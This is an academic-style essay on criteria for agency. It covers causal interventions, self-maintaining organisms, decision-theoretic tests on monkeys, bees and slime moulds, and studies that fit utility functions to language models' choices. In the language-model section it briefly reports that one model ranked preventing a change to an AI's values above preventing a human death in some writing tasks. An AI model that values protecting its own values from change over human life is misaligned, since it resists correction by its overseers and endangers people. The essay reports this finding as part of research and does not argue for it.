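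James Woodward also explains causes through manipulation, but he thinks the theory doesn't need an agent. For him, an intervention on A is anything that changes A, provided it overrides A's usual causes, affects B only through A, and is independent of B's other causes. When the newcomer tossed a coin to decide whether to carry an umbrella, the toss met these conditions because it had nothing to do with the climate, not because she was free. A random gust that blew an umbrella into her hands would also have been an intervention.

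A free choice isn't necessarily an intervention. Suppose a walker takes her umbrella whenever her knee aches, and her knee aches when the air pressure falls. Nobody forces her to take it, but her taking it will be correlated with rain. To exclude this case, we must require that her choice be independent of the other causes of rain. This is one of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, and once we adopt it, we no longer need to mention an agent.

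Causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that produces earthquakes, present another difficulty for Price and Menzies. They reply that such cases resemble others that people can control, such as a small-scale model. Woodward answers that the model has to resemble the earthquake in its causal features, and that we therefore need an idea of causation that goes beyond what agents can do.

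Woodward's reply seems right to me, and it is enough to keep Kenton and colleagues' definition from being circular in this way. But it leaves another circularity, because Woodward explains causation using interventions and interventions using causation. He accepts this because he doesn't aim to reduce causation to something else. Someone who wants to define agents can accept it too, as long as the undefined notion is causation and not agency.

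### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

In both the statistical and the causal approach, an observer chooses the variables. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, think a real agent doesn't need anyone to choose its boundary. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer in the same way, we would have to explain what made the observer a single thing, and if that took another observer, the explanation would never end.

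Their first condition is therefore individuality, meaning that a system must define its own identity and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. The usual example is a cell, whose chemistry produces the membrane that holds it together. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't produce its own casing.

The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be a source of activity in its environment. One test is where the energy comes from. A cell that pumps ions through its membrane uses its own energy, whereas a cell that bursts because water has flooded in does not. A gliding bird, though, gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with tiny wing movements, yet gliding still seems to be something the bird does. Another test is whether changes in the system usually come before changes in its surroundings, but Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that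 such correlations are enough either.

The third condition is normativity, which means that the system must regulate its activity in relation to some norm, so that it can succeed or fail. From the three conditions, they define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a result. The definition applies to very simple cells but isn't restricted to living things.

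It also gives a clearer answer about stones and flames than Markov blankets do. A stone does nothing to maintain itself. A candle flame helps to maintain itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't change its behaviour when the wax runs low. The philosopher Mark Bickhard contrasts the flame with a bacterium, which varies its behaviour in a way that helps to maintain it: it keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is not.

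Whether this definition avoids presupposing agency depends on what "regulates" means. If regulating means controlling something for a purpose, it is already a kind of action. If it means only that some internal process changes the system's exchanges with its surroundings in ways that tend to preserve the system, we can check for it without first deciding what counts as an agent. The second reading seems enough for cells. But it makes survival the basic norm, and people often act against their own survival, so human norms need a further explanation. The definition also leaves out credences, and a bacterium can meet all three conditions without maximising expected utility or even having utilities.

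The physicist Carlo Rovelli proposes a much thinner notion in *Agency in Physics* (2020). He treats agency as the breakdown of an approximation in which a system's behaviour seems to follow from its own state. If we describe a billiard table by the positions and speeds of the balls, we can predict what happens until a player reaches in with a cue. The player is an agent relative to that description, but a complete description that included the player's body would not break down in this way. Rovelli also compares agency with memory. A memory is a trace of a past interaction, an action leaves traces in the future, and both depend on the growth of entropy.

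Rovelli's notion explains why agents affect the future and not the past, but it doesn't distinguish a player who interrupts the game from a falling roof tile that does the same. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, classify Rovelli's notion as weak and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's as strong, and propose one in between. The weak notion is of little use to decision theory unless we add something about why the player interrupted the game.

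### Agency relative to a frame

Rovelli's player is an agent relative to a description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about all agents. It starts from a version of the biological conditions, with adaptivity as a fourth, and argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the system itself doesn't determine. The paper calls the set of these choices a reference frame.

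| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | A person who feels her way with a stick, with or without the stick |
| Source of action | The variables in the causal graph | A system that is an agent in one graph and not in another |
| Goals | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat whose "goal" is the one setting it always gives |
| Adaptivity | Which changes of behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

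The second row comes directly from Kenton and colleagues, who say that their labels depend on the choice of variables. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the graph, the mouse seems to want to be on the right for its own sake. In another of their examples, a learning program consists of an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how good they will be. A detailed graph of the program shows two agents and a coarser graph shows one, and they regard both graphs as accurate.

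Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and no precise definition of a frame. They also leave open how to choose one, though they suggest favouring frames that predict or explain well, in the spirit of Dennett.

Something can depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Both speeds are real, and neither is a matter of opinion. Physics has an exact rule for converting one into the other, and observers in both frames agree about whether the passenger bumps into someone. For agency to be relative in the same way, we would need rules that relate judgments about agency in one frame to those in another, as well as some facts that hold in every frame. Cartesian frames provide a few such rules for boundaries, but not for goals.

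The four choices also seem to me less alike than Abel and colleagues suggest. Including the stick changes which system we are asking about, so two observers who draw the boundary differently need not disagree. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. With adaptivity, the observers can agree about exactly which inputs produce which outputs and differ only over whether to call the pattern "adaptive". But leaving the cheese out of the graph leads to a false claim about the mouse. If the experimenter put the cheese back and moved it, she would find that the mouse didn't care about the right-hand square. Some frames are therefore better than others, so Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice "arbitrary".

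Goals are the hardest case for someone who wants agency to be independent of a frame. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the observer can choose the planner freely, so something else has to rule out the bad interpretations. If the only other constraint is what an observer finds useful, then whether a system has a goal depends on the observer's purposes.

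Barandiaran and colleagues would look for the boundary in the system itself. They require an agent to produce its own boundary, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that it have one. An observer could draw many boundaries around a bacterium, but that doesn't show that the bacterium maintains many membranes. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that self-maintaining systems are the basis of a distinct form of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. If that is right, a cell's goal comes from what it must do to keep existing, and an observer who attributes a different goal to it is wrong.

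This answer doesn't entirely remove the need to choose a frame. A cell in a person's liver maintains its own membrane, the person maintains a body that contains the cell, and the two can come into conflict, as they do in cancer. An observer still has to say which of them the question is about. But each boundary exists whether or not anyone asks about it, and we can't say the same of the line between McCarthy's thermostat and its designer.

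## Whether non-human animals qualify

A bacterium maintains its own boundary, but decision theory also requires an agent to have credences, utilities and options. Biologists and economists have tested whether many animals, and some organisms without brains, choose as consistently as the theory requires. Consistency is only one of the things people mean by calling an animal rational.

### Three meanings of "rational"

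In 2006, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or action rational if it results from reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent enough for some utility function to fit them. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness (roughly, an animal's success in passing on its genes) in the conditions the animal's species evolved in.

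An animal can be rational in one sense and not in another. A bird that always takes the larger of two seeds may meet economists' and biologists' standards of rationality without reasoning at all. An animal that always chose the least nourishing food would be consistent but would soon starve. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) discusses the opposite case, taken from Kacelnik and two colleagues. Some animals sensibly sample poorer food sources to check whether they have improved, and their choices can then look intransitive.

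For example, suppose site A gives a bird 6 seeds per visit and site C gives it 4. Site B gave 2 seeds last time, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it now gives 10. A visit to B yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 seeds on average, which is 2.4 fewer than a visit to A. But if B has improved, the bird can gain 4 extra seeds on each of its next 20 visits, so checking B is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 seeds on average. The bird therefore visits B rather than A. If it finds that B still gives 2 seeds, it then chooses C over B, and it always chooses A over C. An observer who ignores what the bird has learned would see it prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, which is a cycle.

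### Capuchins that trade tokens

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos taught capuchin monkeys to exchange metal discs for food. Three monkeys each had 12 tokens per session to spend on apple or on another food they liked about as much, at one token per piece. The experimenters then halved the price of apple by giving two pieces per token, and cut each monkey's budget to nine or ten tokens so that it could still afford roughly what it had bought before.

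A consistent chooser should not buy less apple after this change, because any combination with less apple that it can buy now was also available before, when it chose something else.

| Monkey | Tokens spent on apple, before | After | Apple pieces per session, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 47% | 69% | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| NN | 42% | 64% | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| AG | 51% | 50% | 6.1 | 9.0 |

All three monkeys passed, but Chen and colleagues point out that a monkey choosing at random could pass too. It would spend about half its tokens on apple, and so get about 6 pieces with the original 12 tokens and about 9 pieces with 9 tokens at the lower price. AG's results match these numbers almost exactly. They also fit a utility function that makes it best to spend a fixed share of the budget on each food, so the test can't distinguish a monkey with these tastes from one that ignores prices.

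FL and NN provide better evidence, because they spent a larger share of their tokens on apple when it became cheaper. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* provides stronger evidence still. Seven monkeys had no significant preference between two brands, but when one became cheaper, six chose it at least 94 per cent of the time and the seventh 70 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also gave five monkeys choices between two experimenters who didn't always hand over the amount of apple they displayed. An experimenter who gave "1 or 2" pieces was equally likely to give either amount.

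| First experimenter | Second experimenter | Trades with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
| Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

In the top row, the monkeys sensibly chose the gamble that could never leave them worse off. In the other two rows, both experimenters gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the one who never took food away. To explain this preference, a utility function has to depend on more than the amount of apple. It can do so by distinguishing "one piece" from "one piece, after seeing two". Finer descriptions made Maurice's holiday choices consistent in the same way.

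Chen and colleagues also infer from the difference between 71 and 79 per cent that losses matter more to the monkeys than gains of the same size. This inference is less secure, because the difference was statistically significant only when they combined the results of all five monkeys, and because they had to assume that the share of trades measures the strength of a preference.

The experiments are some evidence that the monkeys took account of what they would receive, not just what they saw. Monkeys usually find it hard not to reach for the larger of two visible rewards, but these monkeys followed the experimenter with the smaller display from one side of the cage to the other. However, they took 6 to 13 sessions to settle on each pattern, so they may have learned to approach whichever experimenter had brought better results, without any belief about what that person would do next.

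### Rhesus monkeys and the axioms

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, tested two rhesus monkeys in much more detail. Each monkey used a touchscreen to choose between two bundles, each containing known amounts of two drinks. The researchers kept one bundle fixed and adjusted the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. One monkey, for instance, would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for an extra 0.1 ml of grape juice.

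Pastor-Bernier and colleagues used 660 such points of indifference to draw curves joining bundles that a monkey liked equally. The curves for each pair of drinks never crossed. Models fitted to these points predicted new ones with an average error of 0.02 to 0.04 ml. In tests of transitivity, the monkeys' choices went against the predicted ranking in at most 13 per cent of trials on average. When the researchers added a third bundle, the monkeys still chose their favourite most often.

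In this experiment, an animal prefers one bundle to another if it chooses that bundle more than half the time. This definition allows for noisy choices, unlike the test of unique optimality that McGregor and colleagues studied.

The monkeys always received the drinks shown on the screen, so the experiment tests for something like utilities but reveals almost nothing about credences. Experiments with gambles test for both. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys traded off the size of a reward against its probability in an orderly way. The continuity axiom requires that a monkey that prefers a large drink to a medium one, and a medium one to a small one, values some gamble between the large and small drinks exactly as much as the medium drink.

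Monkeys satisfy the independence axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's counterpart to the sure-thing principle, less well. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices between gambles. They rarely reversed a preference, but the strength of their preferences often changed when the axiom required it to stay the same. Cumulative prospect theory predicted their choices better than expected utility theory did. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) found that the two species made comparable choices, so if violating the axiom disqualified monkeys as agents, it would disqualify people too.

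Researchers have also looked for utility in monkeys' brains. Stauffer, Lak and Pastor-Bernier, in *Smarter than humans*, reported that monkeys' dopamine signals are transitive, as their preferences are. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, found neurons that combine the amounts of two juices into a single signal. Dietrich and List hoped economists could use this kind of evidence, which doesn't come from choices. These findings make it more plausible that something in a monkey's brain plays part of the role of utility. To show that a signal plays the whole role, researchers would also have to show that it helps cause the monkey's choices.

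### Bees, jays and slime moulds

In 1994, Sharoni Shafir reported that some honeybees chose intransitively between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. In 2001, Thomas Waite reported intransitive choices by gray jays, which had to go further into a tube to reach more raisins.

A simple rule can produce this pattern. In an invented example, a bee chooses the flower with more nectar unless that flower is over 3 mm deeper than the other.

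| Flower | Depth | Nectar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 mm | 1 microlitre |
| B | 6 mm | 2 microlitres |
| C | 8 mm | 3 microlitres |

The bee chooses B over A and C over B, because the differences in depth are too small to matter. But C is 4 mm deeper than A, so the bee chooses A over C. No utilities for the three flowers fit all three choices, because the bee compares flowers with each other instead of valuing each one separately.

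Slime moulds make comparisons of this kind without a brain. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads over its food. *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (Latty and Beekman, 2010) reports that its choices were transitive but depended on which other options were available. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds in the study chose the better of two foods more often when the experimenters added a third food that was worse than both.

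Random errors alone don't easily explain this. If each food had a fixed value to the slime mould, and errors in judging that value didn't depend on the other foods, adding another food could not make the slime mould choose the best one more often. But it would probably pass the third-bundle test that Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave their monkeys, because it still chose the best food most often. Whether it is consistent therefore depends on whether only the order of its preferences must stay the same, or their strength too.

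Slime moulds can also use evidence that arrives over time. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave them a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which a chooser must sample two options repeatedly to find out which gives more reward. The organism compared the options and combined information from many samples. An observer could describe this as updating a credence, much as an observer using Virgo and colleagues' test could describe a dial that counts rainy days.

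According to *Decision Making in Plants*, parts of the slime mould pulse and influence the rhythms of neighbouring parts, so information about food at one edge can spread through the whole cell. This explains how the slime mould responds as a unit without a nervous system. A physical explanation doesn't rule out beliefs, since a person's behaviour has one too. But to make a good case for beliefs, we would have to show that they predict something that a simple model of the pulses doesn't.

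Biologists often define decisions in a way that avoids this issue. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, counts any selection between perceived alternatives as decision-making, whatever mechanism produces it. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* considers paramecia and pea plants, and asks whether such different organisms have evolved similar ways of resolving trade-offs. The review describes their behaviour as "decision-like" and notes that it occurs without neurons. These definitions allow useful comparisons between species, but they don't settle whether a pea plant has beliefs or desires.

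### Separating belief from desire

To show that an animal has separate states for belief and desire, we need to change one and see whether the other still guides its behaviour. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters made them ill after they ate that food. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that had become ill after eating a different food.

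The lever produced no food during this final test, so the rats could not have learned during it that pressing now had a bad result. The natural explanation is that they had separately learned that the lever produces this food and that the food is no longer worth having, and then combined the two. In later work, rats that had practised for much longer kept pressing anyway, as if from habit, so the same movement can have different causes in the same kind of animal.

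This evidence bears more directly on belief and desire than consistent choice does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ascribing beliefs and desires to an animal also raises the question of whether it can combine their contents in reasoning. The rats seem to do something close to this. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found a related effect in monkeys that drank a large amount of grape juice before testing. The monkeys would then give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. But they kept tasting the grape juice during the test, so this result doesn't separate belief from desire as clearly.

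### Where agency might begin

Philosophers disagree about how much of this psychology an agent needs. Fred Dretske holds that an animal acts for a reason only if the content of its inner states helps explain its behavior. Suppose a bird eats a certain kind of butterfly, becomes ill, and avoids such butterflies afterwards. The inner state that detects these butterflies now causes the bird to avoid them, and the state has this effect because of what it detects. If the bird had inherited this reaction, natural selection would explain why birds have it, but nothing this bird had learned would explain why it turned away.

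The capuchins seem to meet Dretske's condition, since they learned which experimenter to approach. The case of slime moulds is less clear because they reportedly learn to ignore a bitter but harmless substance on the way to food, and learning to stop responding may not be enough to meet the condition.

Kim Sterelny sets a different condition in his later work. He thinks the states most like beliefs track something through several cues and can guide many kinds of behaviour. An insect that runs whenever it feels a puff of air may have a state that detects predators, but that state relies on one cue and guides one behaviour. Adams and Dickinson's rats come closer to meeting this condition, because how they used what they had learned about the lever depended on what they currently wanted. Sterelny's condition resembles Bennett's unity condition, but it concerns the animal's internal states as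 well as the pattern of its behaviour.

Tyler Burge thinks agency begins much earlier than representation. On his view, a paramecium acts when it swims by beating its cilia together, because the movement is a coordinated activity of the whole organism. A person's heartbeat is not an action of that person. This distinction gives us a way, which the revealed preference theorists lacked, to separate actions from other movements without ascribing beliefs. But shivering also involves much of an animal's body and has a useful function, so we would still have to say which coordinated movements count as actions. A paramecium that acts in Burge's sense also need not have credences or utilities, so its actions could provide the options in a decision table but not the values in the cells.

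The two views are compatible if they describe different kinds of agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory may explain only intentional agency, leaving room for more basic kinds. Fuchs similarly allows for agents that don't use quantum mechanics, perhaps including dogs and euglena. The two views still disagree about which kind of agent decision theory is about.

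Following Dennett, Don Ross does not require an agent to have particular inner states. He argued in 2005 that simple animals such as insects fit the economic model of an agent better than people do. An insect's preferences stay much the same throughout its life, while people's preferences change with age and with the people around them, so economists can only roughly treat a person as one agent over a whole life.

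Ross is probably right that stable preferences make an organism easier to model, but Shafir's results on bees show that even insects may lack the consistent preferences the model requires. A creature can also fit the model closely because it has few options and few goals. A thermostat fits better than any insect, since it has two options and regulates only temperature. If fit were the measure of agency, a thermostat would be a better agent than a person. Ross could accept this as a claim about the economic model and deny that economists mean anything more by "agent".

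### The animal's goals and natural selection's

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this usually leads them to the sea, but near a lit road it can lead them inland. We could say that a hatchling wants to reach the sea and mistakes the road for it, or that it only wants to reach the light. We could also say that the hatchling wants nothing, and that natural selection favoured turtles that moved towards light.

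Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent with goals from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between variants. The second is only a metaphor, since selection has no plans and doesn't always increase fitness.

Okasha thinks it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if it has a unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work towards the same overall goal. This usually holds, because an animal's genes mostly reach the next generation together. But some genes spread by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm, even if they make the animal less fertile. The animal's parts then work against each other, so there may be no single goal to ascribe to it.

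A hatchling's traits may all contribute to its survival without its representing the sea, the light or anything else, so unity of purpose doesn't settle what it wants. By Kenton and colleagues' test, we would have a reason to attribute the goal of reaching the sea to each hatchling if hatchlings learned to turn away from lamps that led them inland. If only later generations changed, because more of the hatchlings that ignored lamps survived, the adaptation would belong to the population, as it did with the moths that came to match darker bark. Similarly, if the sampling bird checks poor sites more often when food supplies become less stable, its own behaviour adapts to the value of information. If it checks at the same rate whatever happens, selection may have fixed that rate.

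### Inconsistent choosers

The experiments give little reason to think that less consistent choosers are, in general, worse agents. Choices can fit the theory poorly for several reasons, some of them unrelated to poor decision-making.

Sometimes an animal's choices look inconsistent because its situation has changed and the observer has missed it. In 2004, Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik found that adding a poor option affected how starlings chose between better ones, but only when the birds' energy state differed between the two tests. A hungry bird and a well-fed one can reasonably make different choices, so the mistake was to treat the two tests as the same decision problem. The same explanation might account for some of the slime mould results, but experimenters would have to control for hunger to find out.

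The bee's comparison rule differs in that it produces circular preferences even when nothing else changes. An experimenter could replace flower A with B, then B with C, then C with A, each time just before the bee landed, so that it kept changing course and never fed. If the bee wants nectar, this would be a failure by its own standards. But bees may rarely meet flowers in such a sequence, and a rule that compares two flowers at a time may require less memory than one that assigns a value to every flower. As with the absent-minded driver, the rule should be compared with others that a bee could follow.

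Ant colonies also pose a difficulty for the idea that consistency measures agency. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest are, in some situations, unaffected by the addition of a worse option. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported a case where adding a worse option affected the choices of single ants but not those of whole colonies. If consistency made something a better agent, the colony would be a better agent than the ants in it. List and Pettit might accept that for some groups, but they would ask whether the colony has states that represent its options and motivate its choice, and consistent choices don't establish that it does.

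The capuchin AG is the reverse case. It chose consistently, spending half its tokens on apple whatever the price, but it may not have noticed that the price had changed. FL and NN responded to the change, which is better evidence that they acted for the sake of what they would get.

Extreme inconsistency does matter to agency. If a monkey's choices between two juices were unrelated to their amounts, its thirst or anything it had learned, an observer would have no reason to attribute one desire to it rather than another. An animal with a real but rarely expressed preference could behave the same way, so researchers would need other evidence, such as a stable brain response to the juices.

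## Whether artificial systems qualify

Engineers call many programs agents, often meaning only that a program takes in information and selects outputs, which a thermostat also does. Stricter criteria are harder to apply to programs than to animals, because engineers can separate traits that occur together in an animal. A rat learns, wants things and keeps itself alive, but engineers can build a system that learns without having a body, or one that plays a game brilliantly but no longer learns.

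### Four kinds of system

A policy network for Go, such as AlphaGo's, takes in a board position and gives a probability for each possible move. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, stay fixed once training ends. A system still learning by reinforcement tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

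A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it to predict existing text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. They can put the model inside a program that runs the model's commands and feeds back the results, so that it can work on one task for hundreds of steps.

The main criteria give roughly these verdicts:

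| Criterion | Go network with fixed weights | System still learning by reinforcement | Language model answering questions | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal predicts its outputs better than a short mechanical rule | Yes | Yes, once it has learned | Often | Usually |
| It adapts when its actions have different effects | No, unless someone retrains it | Yes | If the prompt describes the change | If the results reveal the change |
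| It has separate states for belief and desire | Doubtful | Yes, if it plans with a model | Some evidence for belief, less for desire | Some evidence for both |
| It maintains itself and sets its own norms | No | No | No | No |

If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the fixed network would go on surrounding territory, because its input doesn't include the new rule. The learning system would lose many games and then change its play. A language model could change its advice as soon as someone told it the rule, with no change to its weights. With tools, it could also discover some changes itself. If a command that used to save files began to delete them, the model could see that a file was missing and try another command.

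In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn this causal test into a scale. They assess how a system generates actions, represents the link between actions and outcomes, and adapts. The thermostat fails on the last two. They rank a language model below a self-driving car on the second because in their view it represents only correlations between prompts and responses, while the car has a model of what steering does. They argue that a language model's interaction with its environment can give the whole system abilities that the model lacks alone.

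Only deterministic policies pass the test of unique optimality from McGregor and colleagues. Whether a language model is deterministic depends largely on a setting called temperature. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it draws tokens at random. The same weights could therefore pass the test at temperature zero and fail it at a higher setting.

### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

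An experimenter can easily ask a language model for thousands of choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

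They then assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit some of the choices, and the researchers check how well these predict the rest.

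As models grew larger, the predictions became more accurate and cycles became rarer. If a model chose at random between every pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models less than 1 per cent did.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities for individual candidates, weighted by their chances, as Jeffrey's formula requires. This is better evidence of agency than a consistent ranking, because it suggests that something in the model functions partly as credence, as well as utility.

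Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and that the predictions improved with scale. As with the signals in monkeys' brains, this does not show whether the activity helps cause the choices.

When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as indifference. Averaging over the two orders of the outcomes turns such answers into an even split, and the utilities then predict other choices better. This interpretation is sensible, but it assumes that the options are the outcomes rather than the letters. As with the walker who picked up a tripod in an umbrella-shaped bag, the choice alone doesn't show what the options were.

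The basic result has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models. These included GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, but not the most capable systems then available. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

Coherent answers don't require desires, however. A program that predicted an average shopper's choices could give coherent answers without wanting anything in the shop. Transitivity also allows odd rankings, such as one that places five saved lives above ten. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a stricter test, which varies one property of an outcome across seven levels and compares all 21 pairs.

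### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they inferred from models' choices between two options changed little when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation, reworded the request or put unrelated programming logs before it. In earlier studies, models' answers to questionnaires designed for people did shift with the language and order of the questions. Such changes therefore seem to affect questionnaires more than choices between two options.

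Changing the task has a larger effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) reports over 1.2 million choices from five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. In one experiment, they compared 15 countries on six traits, including life expectancy and "better vibes".

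Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's country comparisons in 22 of 60 tests (37 per cent). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 tests and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The overall order barely changed between tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, for two when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

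The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also changed between tasks. For the median pair, the ratio of utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. Sampling error probably accounts for some of this, since the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. It is much less likely to explain why all five models shifted towards poorer countries in video scripts and towards richer ones when no task was stated.

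A model with consistent preferences could still show these shifts. A journalist may choose one example for a newspaper and another for a joke among friends without changing her mind about either. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether what changed was the model's preferences or its inference about what the user wants. A change in preferences would be a change in utilities, while a change in that inference would mean a different decision with the same utilities.

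### Whether the utilities guide action

In decision theory, a utility function has to bear on what an agent does. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models meet this condition by asking them open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time. But naming a painting to save from a hypothetical fire is still answering a question about preferences.

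Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted a separate ranking of outcomes for each model. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

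| First version | Second version | First version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Success funds a high-ranked outcome | Success funds a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do well | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | No outcome promised | 40.5% |

The top row is based on 8,400 pairs of texts, and its confidence interval, from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, includes an even split. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

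Whether this counts against the fitted utilities depends on the disutility of effort. Suppose extra care would raise the chance of winning by 10 percentage points but lower utility by 1 unit. An expected utility maximiser would take extra care for an outcome worth 20, where the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 = 2, but not for one worth 5, where it is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If care had no disutility, the maximiser would do its best in both cases, so equal quality would be expected. But the models were not doing their best, because urging them to do well improved their work. Apparently, the outcomes they had ranked highly did not motivate them to make that improvement.

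The models may also not have believed the sponsor's promise. Someone who wants a million pounds won't write a better essay for a stranger who obviously doesn't have it. The bottom row of the table is somewhat at odds with this explanation, since the prospect of funding harm did affect the work. But training against harmful requests might make a model react that way to the words alone, whether or not it believed the sponsor.

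The experiment shows that the utilities fitted to a model's answers can fail to predict how well the model does its work. It doesn't show that language models lack desires, since a conscientious translator has desires and still works equally well for causes she likes and causes she merely tolerates.

Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimates describe the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do. To predict what a system will do in a task, it seems better to fit utilities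 to its choices in that task than to its opinions about the state of the world.

### Using abilities towards a given goal

For a goal that someone has given the model, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, calculates its score as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent, so repeated readings help. Random choices give towers of 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 17 cm with its measuring skills but averages 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

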